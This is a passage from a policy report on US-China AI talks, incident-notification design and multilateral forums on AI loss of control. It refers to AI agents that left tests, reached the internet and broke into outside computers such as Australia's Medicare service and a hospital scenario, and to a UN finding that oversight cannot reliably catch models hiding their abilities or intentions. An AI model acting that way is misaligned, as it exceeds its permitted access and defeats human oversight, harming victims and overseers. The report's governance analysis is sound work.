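The disagreement depends partly on how much harm people expect from a loss of control. In the earlier worked example, the prize for winning the race was 100. Suppose a loss of control anywhere would do the United States 1,000 in harm, and publishing a method would lower the chance of a Chinese accident by one percentage point. The United States then gains 10 from publishing, so publishing is worthwhile as long as the method gives China less than a tenth of the prize. Someone who puts the harm at 200 should favor publishing only if the method gives China less than a fiftieth. Neither answer depends on whether China publishes anything, which is the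 reasoning behind the proposal.

The calculation omits the chance that a safer method leads a cautious state to start racing. This matters less if both countries are already racing, as they arguably are.

The objection is therefore strong against publishing training methods that a rival lacks and weak against publishing descriptions of failures, monitoring techniques and test procedures. The United States could decide on training methods case by case and release the rest at once. It would have to persuade or pay the companies to take part, because they do much of this research and can profit from methods that make models more dependable. An unconditional promise to publish would also give up a bargaining chip if China wanted the research enough to offer restraint in return.

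### A sample incident notice

OpenAI's email to Australia is a real example of a notice. In it, the company plainly described what the agent had done to the server, listed what it had found no evidence of, such as access to personal information, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. But the email described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and arrived in an inbox for tips from the public.

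A notice between governments would need to include more. Suppose an agent under test at a company in Country A has reached the internet, is running on rented servers in Country B, and has used them to enter a hospital group's computers in Country C. The table sets out a notice Country A might send. The third column shows what it would probably tell a rival through a confidential stability channel, such as the alert channel the United States and China have agreed on. The fourth shows what it would have to disclose under rules modelled on the health regulations.

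| Field | Sample entry | Stability channel | Public-health style notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Duty officer at Country A's cyber agency, available at all hours | Included | Required |
| Dates | Began about 2 March; discovered 5 March | Discovery only; **withholds** how long nobody noticed | Both dates required |
| Event | An AI agent left a test and entered outside computers | Included | Required |
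| Intent | No person or agency ordered this; record of the agent's instructions attached | Included, as the main purpose of the message | Optional, because the duty applies whatever the cause |
| Places | Servers in Country B, hospitals in Country C | Only places that concern the recipient; **withholds** the rest | Every affected country required |
| Status | Test halted; two copies may still be running | Included | Required |
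| How to recognise it | Network addresses and account names the agent has used | Included, in confidence | Required, for network operators everywhere |
| Harm | Hospital records copied; no known injuries | **Withholds** harm to others | Required |
| Developer | The company's name; an unreleased model | **Withholds** both | Company required, so that its partners can check their systems |
| Capabilities | Can find software flaws nobody knew about | **Withholds** anything the attack has not already revealed | General description required |
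| Cause | Test network connected to the internet by mistake; cause in training unknown | **Withholds** | Required once known, without training details |
| Action and help wanted | Block the listed addresses and send back any records of contact | Included | Required |
| Confidence and next update | Moderate; update in 12 hours | Optional | Required |

Both versions contain nearly everything a defender would need in the first hours: what is happening, how to recognise it and whether it has stopped. A government could send the short version to its rival at once and the fuller one to every country within a day or so. Country C's hospitals would badly need the fuller version, because the short, confidential one might go only to a rival government that has no duty to pass it on.

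The developer, the model's capabilities and the cause are harder to report. Naming the company could drive away customers and invite lawsuits, and describing what the model can do would show a rival how far ahead its owner is. Country A could give these details to a few technical experts who have promised confidentiality, as METR's staff do with companies. The sender would also be unsure of much of the notice. Within weeks, Anthropic changed its account of what its own models had believed, even though it had all the records, so the first version of the notice would probably be wrong about the cause.

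## US-China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

Washington and Beijing have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but neither has published rules for what a warning should contain. The agreement followed three years of on-and-off talks in which officials sometimes described AI as a danger to everyone and sometimes as a problem between two rivals.

| Meeting | Who handled AI | Result | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
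| Geneva, May 2024 | China's foreign ministry; the US National Security Council and State Department | An exchange of views | Any joint project |
| Lima, November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | How anyone would check |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | A promise of government talks on AI | Agenda and participants |
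| Washington, September 2026 | Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, then the presidents | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident, and who answers |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi, with Bessent | By Bessent's account, a human in every major military operation | How it would work |

### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on the risks of advanced AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the foreign ministry department that manages relations with the United States led for China, with support from the science and industry ministries, the planning agency and the internet regulator. The US National Security Council and State Department sent officials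 who worked on AI safety and critical technologies.

Geopolitechs infers that China, which sent diplomats, saw the meeting mainly as a way to steady the relationship, as climate talks had once been, while Washington, which sent security officials, saw it as a specialised channel for managing security risks.

Afterwards the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. China wanted the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI, which the United States did not endorse. Both sides said that AI carried serious risks, but they issued no joint statement.

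The Lima statement, six months later, was much more specific. On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that commitment for their own arsenals in 2022, so the new development was that China had joined them. The statement required no change to either military's known practices and did not mention the companies that build frontier AI.

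### The trade negotiators take over

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and showed little interest in AI safety talks at first. His officials spent much more time on the export controls that keep the best American chips out of China. By the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had worried officials in several countries, and AI was back on the agenda.

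On 19 May, a few days after the visit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo spoke of AI serving the common welfare of the international community. Trump was less definite when asked on Fox News about guardrails "so that AI does not go crazy". He said the two leaders had discussed guardrails, but that these were hard to agree on while the countries were competing.

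Bessent spoke for the American side, which is unusual for a Treasury secretary on AI. Fudan University cites a Reuters report that both governments were coordinating AI issues mainly through their trade negotiating teams, because those teams met often and had a stable channel. The Fudan analysts therefore expected the dialogue to lean towards trade matters, including export controls. By September, the two governments were using the trade channel for AI talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the Chinese commerce ministry's statement that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, during the eighth round of trade talks.

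China's foreign ministry, which had led in Geneva, seems to have stepped back. On 8 October a reporter asked its spokesperson, Mao Ning, when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao suggested asking the department responsible, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

So the talks belong to neither diplomatic tradition, because neither arms control officials nor scientists and regulators run them. One advantage is that Washington and Beijing need trade talks enough to keep returning to them, whereas rivals tend to break off security talks when relations sour.

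The disadvantage is that trade negotiators are used to exchanging one thing for another. A Chinese negotiator could offer quicker incident warnings in return for better chips, and an American one could hold back a warning system until China bought more soybeans. A warning about an escaped model is worth giving even if the other side offers nothing in return, so it is a poor thing to bargain with. AI and trade have already become closely linked in the talks. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) describes a single speech in which Bessent presented the AI dialogue alongside a Board of Trade, a Board of Investment and Chinese purchases of soybeans and coal.

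The published texts mention no AI company, although companies would usually be the first to know of an accident. In May Bessent said that all the safety work leading American companies had done with the government was voluntary. A Treasury official with a direct line to Beijing might therefore have nothing to pass on until a company chose to report an accident. Third countries are also missing, and the best-known victims of the 2026 incidents were outside China.

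### One agreement, two texts

On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng in New York, four days before Xi was due at the White House. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The presidents then approved a dialogue and an incident channel. Each government published its own version, and both appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

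In the American text, the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the next exchange would take place "by" November, while in the Chinese text it is an "AI Dialogue" and the exchange would take place "in" November. Neither text includes the phrase about threats to national security, so the channel is now simply for "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one.

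The difference in name comes from Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had told the UN General Assembly that American government documents would stop using it. The White House said the two sides had agreed on the new term, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese government, however, continued to use "AI".

Researchers would use "superintelligence (SI) incident" to mean a catastrophe that has never happened, while in Trump's usage it could mean any fault in any chatbot. Officials on both sides presumably know that they are talking about the same technology, but the label leaves it unclear whether loss of control is the subject of the dialogue or one item among dozens, and it would be better to settle that before an emergency.

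The phrase "strategic stability" is also weak evidence that the two governments treat AI as a stability issue, because its meaning has changed. In 1990, the Americans and Soviets used it to discuss forces that could survive an attack. Xinhua's list of eight outcomes from the visit opens with an agreement to build a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and the AI dialogue comes seventh. In the list, the phrase describes good relations in general, on terms Beijing likes. A People's Daily commentary on the visit explained it as respect for each other's sovereignty and core interests, fairness in which neither side seeks absolute advantage, and equality between the two states.

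On 28 September, Chinese spokesperson Guo Jiakun described AI talks with Washington both as a way to make AI benefit people widely and as part of building strategic stability, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report. Beijing does not treat the two framings as alternatives. Guo also repeated that the United Nations should be central to governing AI. The practical risk lies in the term "core interests", which for China includes Taiwan. If the AI dialogue is part of a relationship defined by respect for those interests, Beijing could suspend it over an American arms sale to Taiwan, as it suspended military consultations after Nancy Pelosi visited the island.

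Neither government put the AI channel under its armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed at the same summit to speed up work on military crisis communications, which Xinhua listed as a separate matter between the two militaries. There could soon be two channels, and it is not obvious which one an American official should use if an American AI agent turned up inside a Chinese naval network. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said what kinds of incident would justify using the AI channel or what each side would tell the other.

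### Shared risks and misunderstandings

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the talks in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Bessent also expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. China's public summary listed none of these subjects.

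Guarding against shared risks is a form of cooperation against a common threat, while preventing misunderstanding is the classic purpose of a hotline. One channel can serve both purposes, but they require different messages. American officials would need to explain how to recognise a dangerous agent so that Chinese engineers could stop it. They would also need to convince Chinese leaders that nobody in Washington ordered the agent's attack, so that China does not retaliate.

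An example with invented numbers shows how hard the second job is. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a ministry's computers and think there is a 30 per cent chance that it got there by accident. Washington then says it was an accident. An innocent government would always say this, but a guilty one might say it half the time, so the officials should raise their estimate only to about 46 per cent. If Washington also sends records that a guilty government could fake one time in ten, the estimate should rise to about 81 per cent. If Washington had instead warned Beijing before anyone there noticed the agent, which a spy agency would do perhaps one time in twenty, the estimate should be about 90 per cent.

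A prompt warning is therefore more useful than a good explanation afterwards, even if the only goal is to avoid a clash. That makes the stability channel more like public health, which depends on early reporting. It also makes the companies' slow reporting a diplomatic problem. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in, and with the same delay a Chinese ministry would have had plenty of time to find the agent itself.

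Former American officials think safety talks also serve US interests by giving Washington useful insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They may well be right, but Chinese officials can read about this view in the South China Morning Post, and a government that suspects the other side of using talks to learn its weaknesses will send people who know very little.

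### Did the November exchange happen?

The two governments had promised another round by or in November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that they had still announced no separate date as of 17 November. The atmosphere that week was poor. On the 16th the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The United States had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. China News Service reported that Mao Ning, asked about the agreement, called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed and exclusive circles.

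Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a digest of other outlets' news, reports Trump as saying that the two had agreed on minimum guardrails and had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". That account does not mention a round of the AI dialogue, and Bessent did not report one after returning home.

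The promised round therefore seems either not to have taken place or to have consisted of the conversations between the leaders and their staff in Shenzhen. The American wording is consistent with the second reading, since Bessent had said that the summit itself would advance the dialogue. Neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting by the end of the month. This is a weak start for a body that had existed for two months, but not a fatal one, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

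Shenzhen did produce a promise about military AI, which Bessent described on CNBC on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from that interview: that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that no major operation should be launched without human involvement.

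The first wording would cover a drone choosing a target, but the other two might allow a swarm of drones to choose thousands of targets once a general had launched the operation. "Involved" could mean giving an order, approving a recommendation in ten seconds or being somewhere in the building. Xi's words in the Chinese account are broader than all three because they cover all AI, but they are also vaguer and express a wish. Neither side had explained by 28 November how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

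### Why the clearest promises concern weapons

Since 2023 the two governments have made two fairly clear promises about how they will use AI, one in Lima and one in Shenzhen, and both concern armed force. On everything else they have agreed only to talk or to set up a channel for talks. This may seem to show that AI is a strategic stability problem and that its military use is the natural subject for diplomacy.

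The weapons agreements do not show that AI belongs in strategic stability talks. Weapons belong to governments, so two presidents can promise to keep humans in charge of them without consulting a company or passing a law. A promise about frontier models would bind OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, so the presidents would first need those companies' cooperation. The weapons promises were also easy to make, because no general wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its own and neither side has to prove that it is keeping its word. We would expect the same agreements whether stability talks were the right place for AI or leaders had simply picked the easiest topic.

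A better test would be a promise that restricted what a country could do, such as a verifiable limit on how autonomous a new weapon could be. Past arms control agreements have included such promises. The US-China AI talks have not produced one, whether loss of control was framed as a shared hazard or as a matter of strategic stability.

The weapons promises would also have made no difference to any of the publicly reported incidents of 2026. An agent can break into a power grid's computers without anyone approving a major military operation.

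The incident channel, by contrast, is at least meant for accidents. It is the only thing the two governments have agreed on that would have been useful in July if the company the agents entered had been Chinese. It is still empty, probably more because the agreement is recent and an incident is hard to define than because the governments doubt the danger is real.

### What each government says it wants

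Trump has held fairly consistently that AI is mostly a great thing, that the contest is mainly between the United States and China, and that the United States is winning by a lot. In May he told Fox News that putting on guardrails "does not really work that way too much" between competitors. In September, after agreeing to the alert system, he was still reluctant to add new guardrails because he feared losing the American lead. The same reasoning rules out a pause, since each side would expect the other to use the time to get ahead.

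In May, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the Chinese were willing to have a sensible discussion because the United States was ahead. After Shenzhen, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. On this view, cooperation depends on that lead, so anything that narrows it, including generous sharing of safety research, would undermine the talks.

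By contrast, Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington was interested in an AI summit because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Each side says the other came to the table out of weakness. They cannot both be right about who is ahead, but the claims help each leader avoid looking at home as if he needs the talks.

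Xi has repeatedly called for human control of AI. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted his call for safeguards at the White House with Trump's resistance to curbs. The two leaders do differ, but less than this contrast may suggest. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both rebuffed calls from within the American technology industry to slow development because of fears about controlling AI. Xi wants AI to stay under human control without China slowing its development, and many American executives would say the same about AI in the United States.

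Chinese state media also distinguish genuine security threats, such as an escaped model, from ordinary competition, such as a cheap Chinese model that wins American customers. The distinction is sensible, but it also suits Beijing because it makes American chip controls look like a way to compete rather than a security measure. Treasury Secretary Bessent draws the line differently, since the Chinese models that worry him are both commercial products and security threats. Any agreement on "AI incidents" has to deal with this disagreement. If criminals in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, Washington might count the attack as an incident while Beijing might treat it as a commercial matter.

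The most striking Chinese statement came in November 2026, in an essay from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay does not set policy, and the leadership may have other reasons to alarm the party officials who read the journal, such as tightening control of Chinese companies. But it suggests that the subject is respectable in Beijing, and officials who accept its warning would have their own reason to want the incident channel to work.

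Governments' actions are better evidence of their priorities than their statements. The United States tightened chip controls three days before a summit at which it hoped to discuss shared risks. China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is still allowed to buy, according to Bessent, because it is trying to build its own supply. Neither country has yet slowed development of a model, opened a laboratory or published a report of one of its own incidents for the other's benefit. Their actions fit a race between rivals who would each like a warning system, provided that it doesn't make them lose ground.

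### Designs for the dialogue

Most outside proposals take that situation as given. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, favours a dialogue that continues between summits. The case for this has grown stronger since September, because a round of talks that depends on the leaders' calendars can be absorbed into a summit, as November's apparently was. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026), by Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, makes a related point in its title. American and Russian duty officers test their emergency lines around the clock. An AI line that nobody used until the first disaster would have untested equipment, operators who had never spoken to each other and no agreed vocabulary.

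The Center for American Progress has instead proposed specific results for the two governments to agree on. This gives politicians the announcements they want and makes failure visible. But a leader who needs an announcement will choose the easiest item on the list, and the record since Lima suggests which items those are. The centre's proposal to publish alignment research whatever China does avoids this problem because it does not require an agreement.

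Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, more modestly suggests that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he thinks distrust could derail even these. Descriptions of failures and rules for halting a test would qualify, since a rival would gain little from them beyond safety. Such exchanges would let engineers from the two countries meet before a crisis, if both governments allowed it. Tariff negotiators currently run the talks.

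Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also thinks a sweeping framework is unrealistic and wants narrow work on risks that both sides clearly share. Xiao proposes technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, exercises in which officials rehearse an AI crisis, discussions of terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. Xiao is concerned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack, as were the American players in RAND's crisis exercises, which had no Chinese participants. Under Xiao's proposal, the two governments could each run the same scenario at home and compare notes afterwards, which would reveal much less than testing each other's models. Discussions of terminology would be useful because the two governments have not agreed on what to call the subject of their talks.

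According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Washington and Moscow had contacts for use in a crisis, but Washington and Beijing still lack shared criteria for when an AI incident warrants a notification and a common understanding of how to respond to one. A technical fault could then look like an attack even if the channel between them worked perfectly.

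It is possible to try out some criteria on the incidents of 2026. The triggers below are illustrations, and neither government has proposed them.

| A notice is due when an AI agent... | 2026 cases it would have covered | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| threatens national security | Perhaps the Medicare break-in | Each government judges for itself, in private |
| enters computers in the other country | None publicly known | Misses an agent that is spreading through third countries |
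| enters any outside computers without permission | Hugging Face, Medicare and Anthropic's four cases | Many notices, most of them minor and embarrassing |
| copies itself outside its developer's control | None reported | Clear and rare, but perhaps too late |

The version Bessent and He discussed in September resembles the first row, which is the most natural for a stability channel and the easiest to evade. The third is closest to the health regulations, under which officials report suspicious events before they know how serious they are. Two rivals who distrust each other would probably not accept the third row for everything. They might accept the second and fourth as binding and send the rest as routine messages without names, which would also give the duty officers regular work.

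LaRoche's point about responses is harder to address with a list. A warning is useful only if the recipient responds sensibly, and the sender has to expect that before sending it. Washington might hesitate to tell Beijing that an American AI agent was loose in Chinese networks if it expected China to announce the fact, demand compensation and cut off American companies. A short agreed sequence would help. The recipient would acknowledge the notice, block the listed addresses, return its records of the agent's activity and hold off on retaliation for a fixed period, say 48 hours, while technical staff compared evidence. Soviet and American negotiators never wrote anything so detailed for their hotline and mostly managed without it, but they were dealing with weapons whose owners knew where they were.

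## Multilateral forums that treat AI as a common danger

The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September would carry warnings only between the two of them. Australia, whose Medicare service an American agent entered in June, would depend on one of them to pass a warning on. Since 2023 governments have set up several wider forums on AI, and every UN member now has a seat in at least one. Members of these forums have agreed on a good deal about losing control of AI, but they have made almost no commitments to share information with each other.

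| Forum | Who belongs | Are the US and China both in? | What members must disclose | On losing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Nothing | Lists "issues of control" among frontier risks |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | Experts nominated by over 30 countries and organisations | China only; the US withheld its backing | Nothing | A chapter on causes and likelihood |
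| UN scientific panel, 2026 | 40 scientists in a personal capacity | Two scientists from each | Nothing | No reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems |
| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | All 193 member states | Yes, the US at working level | Nothing | Human oversight came under one of four themes |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | 29 signatories | China only | No known duty | Mostly concerned with access and development |
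| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | About ten governments | US only | No binding duty | A subject of some members' tests |
| Manchester Compact, proposed 2026 | The G20, if it agrees | Both are in the G20 | Developers would report incidents quickly | The first of four guardrails |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the result a major diplomatic achievement because Brazil, India and Indonesia signed the same commitment as the United States, the EU and China. The UK government recorded in its chair's statement that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing, though they differed over which risks to put first. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), Chinese leaders repeatedly praised the summit, and Premier Li Qiang and Foreign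 Minister Wang Yi called for measures to prevent a loss of human control.

In Seoul the following May, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks. The pledge was voluntary, but it was the closest the summits came to a disclosure rule, and it may have had some effect. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

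The Paris summit of February 2025 drew 100 countries but shifted the focus away from safety. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes banners promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The organisers sidelined the scientists' safety report and set aside no time for companies to account for the promises they had made in Seoul. The United States and Britain did not sign the final declaration, though China did. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

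Common Dreams reported that at the New Delhi summit a year later, India's technology minister hoped more than 80 countries would endorse the declaration, while the American delegation rejected global governance of AI. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* summarises a session on safety in which Alondra Nelson, an adviser on the International AI Safety Report, wanted more attention to manipulation, lost autonomy, anxiety about jobs and social cohesion.

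The summits' agenda broadened as the guest list grew, but this may not be the cause. Bletchley already included large developing countries, and its British hosts still kept the discussion on extreme risks. Among later hosts, France wanted investment and India wanted wider access to AI. Four summits are too few to separate the effect of more guests from that of a new host, though the host looks at least as important.

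### Two reports with the same chair

The summits' most durable product is the International AI Safety Report. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to focus on risks from frontier AI, partly because a new UN panel would cover the wider range of issues.

Two professors from Tsinghua University were among the senior advisers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed drafts, but no Chinese AI developer appears on the list of industry reviewers. The American government commented on drafts and then declined to back the final version.

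In the chapter on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues identify three features of a system's surroundings that affect the danger: how critical the systems it touches are, what it can reach (the internet or rented computers, for instance), and what it has permission to do. Officials could write rules about all three, and report on them abroad, without knowing how a model works inside. The chapter also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how capable a model must be before the risk of it undermining control is high enough that safeguards should be mandatory. In the laboratory games, this kind of uncertainty about a threshold stopped groups from cooperating.

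The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted it to do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for global warming, according to Arab News' *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI*. The Assembly confirmed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States voted against, but the panel includes two Americans, along with two Chinese scientists and members from Russia, Iran and 33 other countries.

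The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) finds that the risk of losing control of AI grows significantly as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that existing oversight cannot reliably catch a model that hides its abilities or intentions. The panel also notes that developers reportedly use AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code, which may speed up progress and make control harder still. It wants incident-reporting rules to address who had operational control when an agent did harm, which became a practical question after the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins.

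The panel's report is good evidence that fear of losing control of AI is not confined to the West. It is weaker as a second confirmation of the science, because some of the same people worked on the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the panel, and at least two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to it. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity and make no policy recommendations, so a government can welcome their findings without acting on them.

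### What the scientists ask of states

Some scientists have gone much further in their own meetings. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers, mostly from China and the West. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua have all taken part. Their published statements make specific requests:

- At Ditchley Park in England, in October 2023, they asked governments to require registration of models above a certain capability and to track AI incidents. They also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.
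- In Beijing, in March 2024, they proposed red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- In Venice, in September 2024, they called AI safety a global public good. They asked states to prepare for emergencies together through registration, disclosure and agreed tripwires, meaning warning signs that would trigger action.
- In Shanghai, in July 2025, they asked governments to make developers show that a system is safe before deploying it, and to agree on red lines that others can verify.

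Governments have signed nothing as precise as the Beijing statement. Its signatories don't represent any state, and few of them run a laboratory that could keep such a promise. Their influence would have to spread informally, as the idea of warhead locks did in the 1960s. The statement's rule on self-improvement also shows how quickly wording can become outdated. If AI writes most of a company's code and a tired engineer approves it, the company has arguably followed the letter of the rule.

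### All 193 states in Geneva

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, a few days after the panel reported. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, academics and civil society. Six months of consultation had brought in more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to give top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries develop and use AI themselves. Most other groups ranked safety first.

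For a government with no frontier developer, it makes sense to rank access to AI above loss of control. Such a government can do little to reduce the chance that an AI escapes from a laboratory in California or Beijing, whereas better access could help its clinics and schools within a year or two. But this ranking suggests that talks among all countries on loss of control would soon turn into talks about how to share the benefits, as the talks on sharing pathogens did.

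The United States sent a White House science adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. According to Tanner and colleagues, several experts who discussed the meeting two weeks later thought it was the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### The institutes that see the models

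The least open of these forums has the best information. It is a network, formed in 2024, of institutes that several governments set up to test advanced models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Australia and several European members. China was not in the network, although its leadership had committed to creating a similar institute.

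Leading companies let the British and American institutes test their models, sometimes before release. The American institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The network works mainly on testing methods, and its members have no binding duty to share their findings.

The US government's knowledge of frontier models may also be moving further from the network. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency are in charge of the scheme, while the standards body that houses the American institute has only a consultative role. The Treasury also runs the AI talks with China, so it could know about a dangerous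 model and be able to raise it with Beijing, but have no particular reason to tell other members of the network, such as Kenya.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, proposes a treaty that would build on the institutes. Models above a threshold of computing power would be audited, and a network of institutes would oversee the audits and have the authority to pause development. This would be the strongest of the proposed arrangements, but a network without China could not pause a Chinese model, and China would probably not accept auditors from a network it had not joined.

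### Does a wide membership bring warning and legitimacy?

Quartz reported that James Cleverly, then British foreign secretary, defended the guest list at Bletchley by saying that with only "Euro-Atlantic and China, we would miss stuff". The incidents of 2026 give this argument limited support, since the publicly known warnings came from the companies, AISI, Hugging Face and outside researchers. None came through a multilateral forum, and these forums have no duty officers to receive warnings.

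Most countries are also poorly placed to send warnings. The UN panel found that most states, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, notes that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures. Open-weight models are the exception because anyone running a copy may be the first to see it misbehave.

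The better argument for wide membership is that warnings have to reach everyone, since an agent loose on the internet can turn up in any country. Wide membership may also make rules more legitimate. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) object that a few people in a handful of companies are making choices that could affect everyone alive, including whether to build systems far more capable than humans. They argue that if everyone bears the risk, everyone has a claim to a say and to a share of the benefits. This is a serious moral argument, and the 117 votes for the UN panel suggest that many governments accept something like it, but it has not persuaded the government whose companies lead the field.

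### Does it leave out those able to act?

The UN panel reports that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. An agreement between the two would cover about 90 per cent of that capacity. They could do less than these figures suggest, because companies rent computers abroad and open-weight models run almost anywhere. Still, very few countries would need to agree on a rule for how to train the most capable models.

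Broad forums have mostly included the countries and companies needed to address loss of control of AI, but have discussed other subjects. China has taken part in nearly all of them. The United States has an open seat at the UN but has chosen to send junior representatives or vote no. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the G7 leaders for lunch in France in June. In July, the heads of Nvidia and Amazon joined several presidents on a new UN-backed commission, but it gave priority to connecting the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, which is worthwhile but unrelated to controlling AI systems.

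Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that states first adopt a general convention on AI, then a separate safety protocol that a core group could join immediately and that would eventually apply to everyone. The protocol would leave low-risk AI alone, license riskier systems, confine the most dangerous permitted work to a joint international laboratory and ban anything too dangerous to build safely. The order is sensible, but the core group would need to include both the United States and China, and neither has shown any interest in moving its best work to a joint laboratory.

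### A compact on extreme risk

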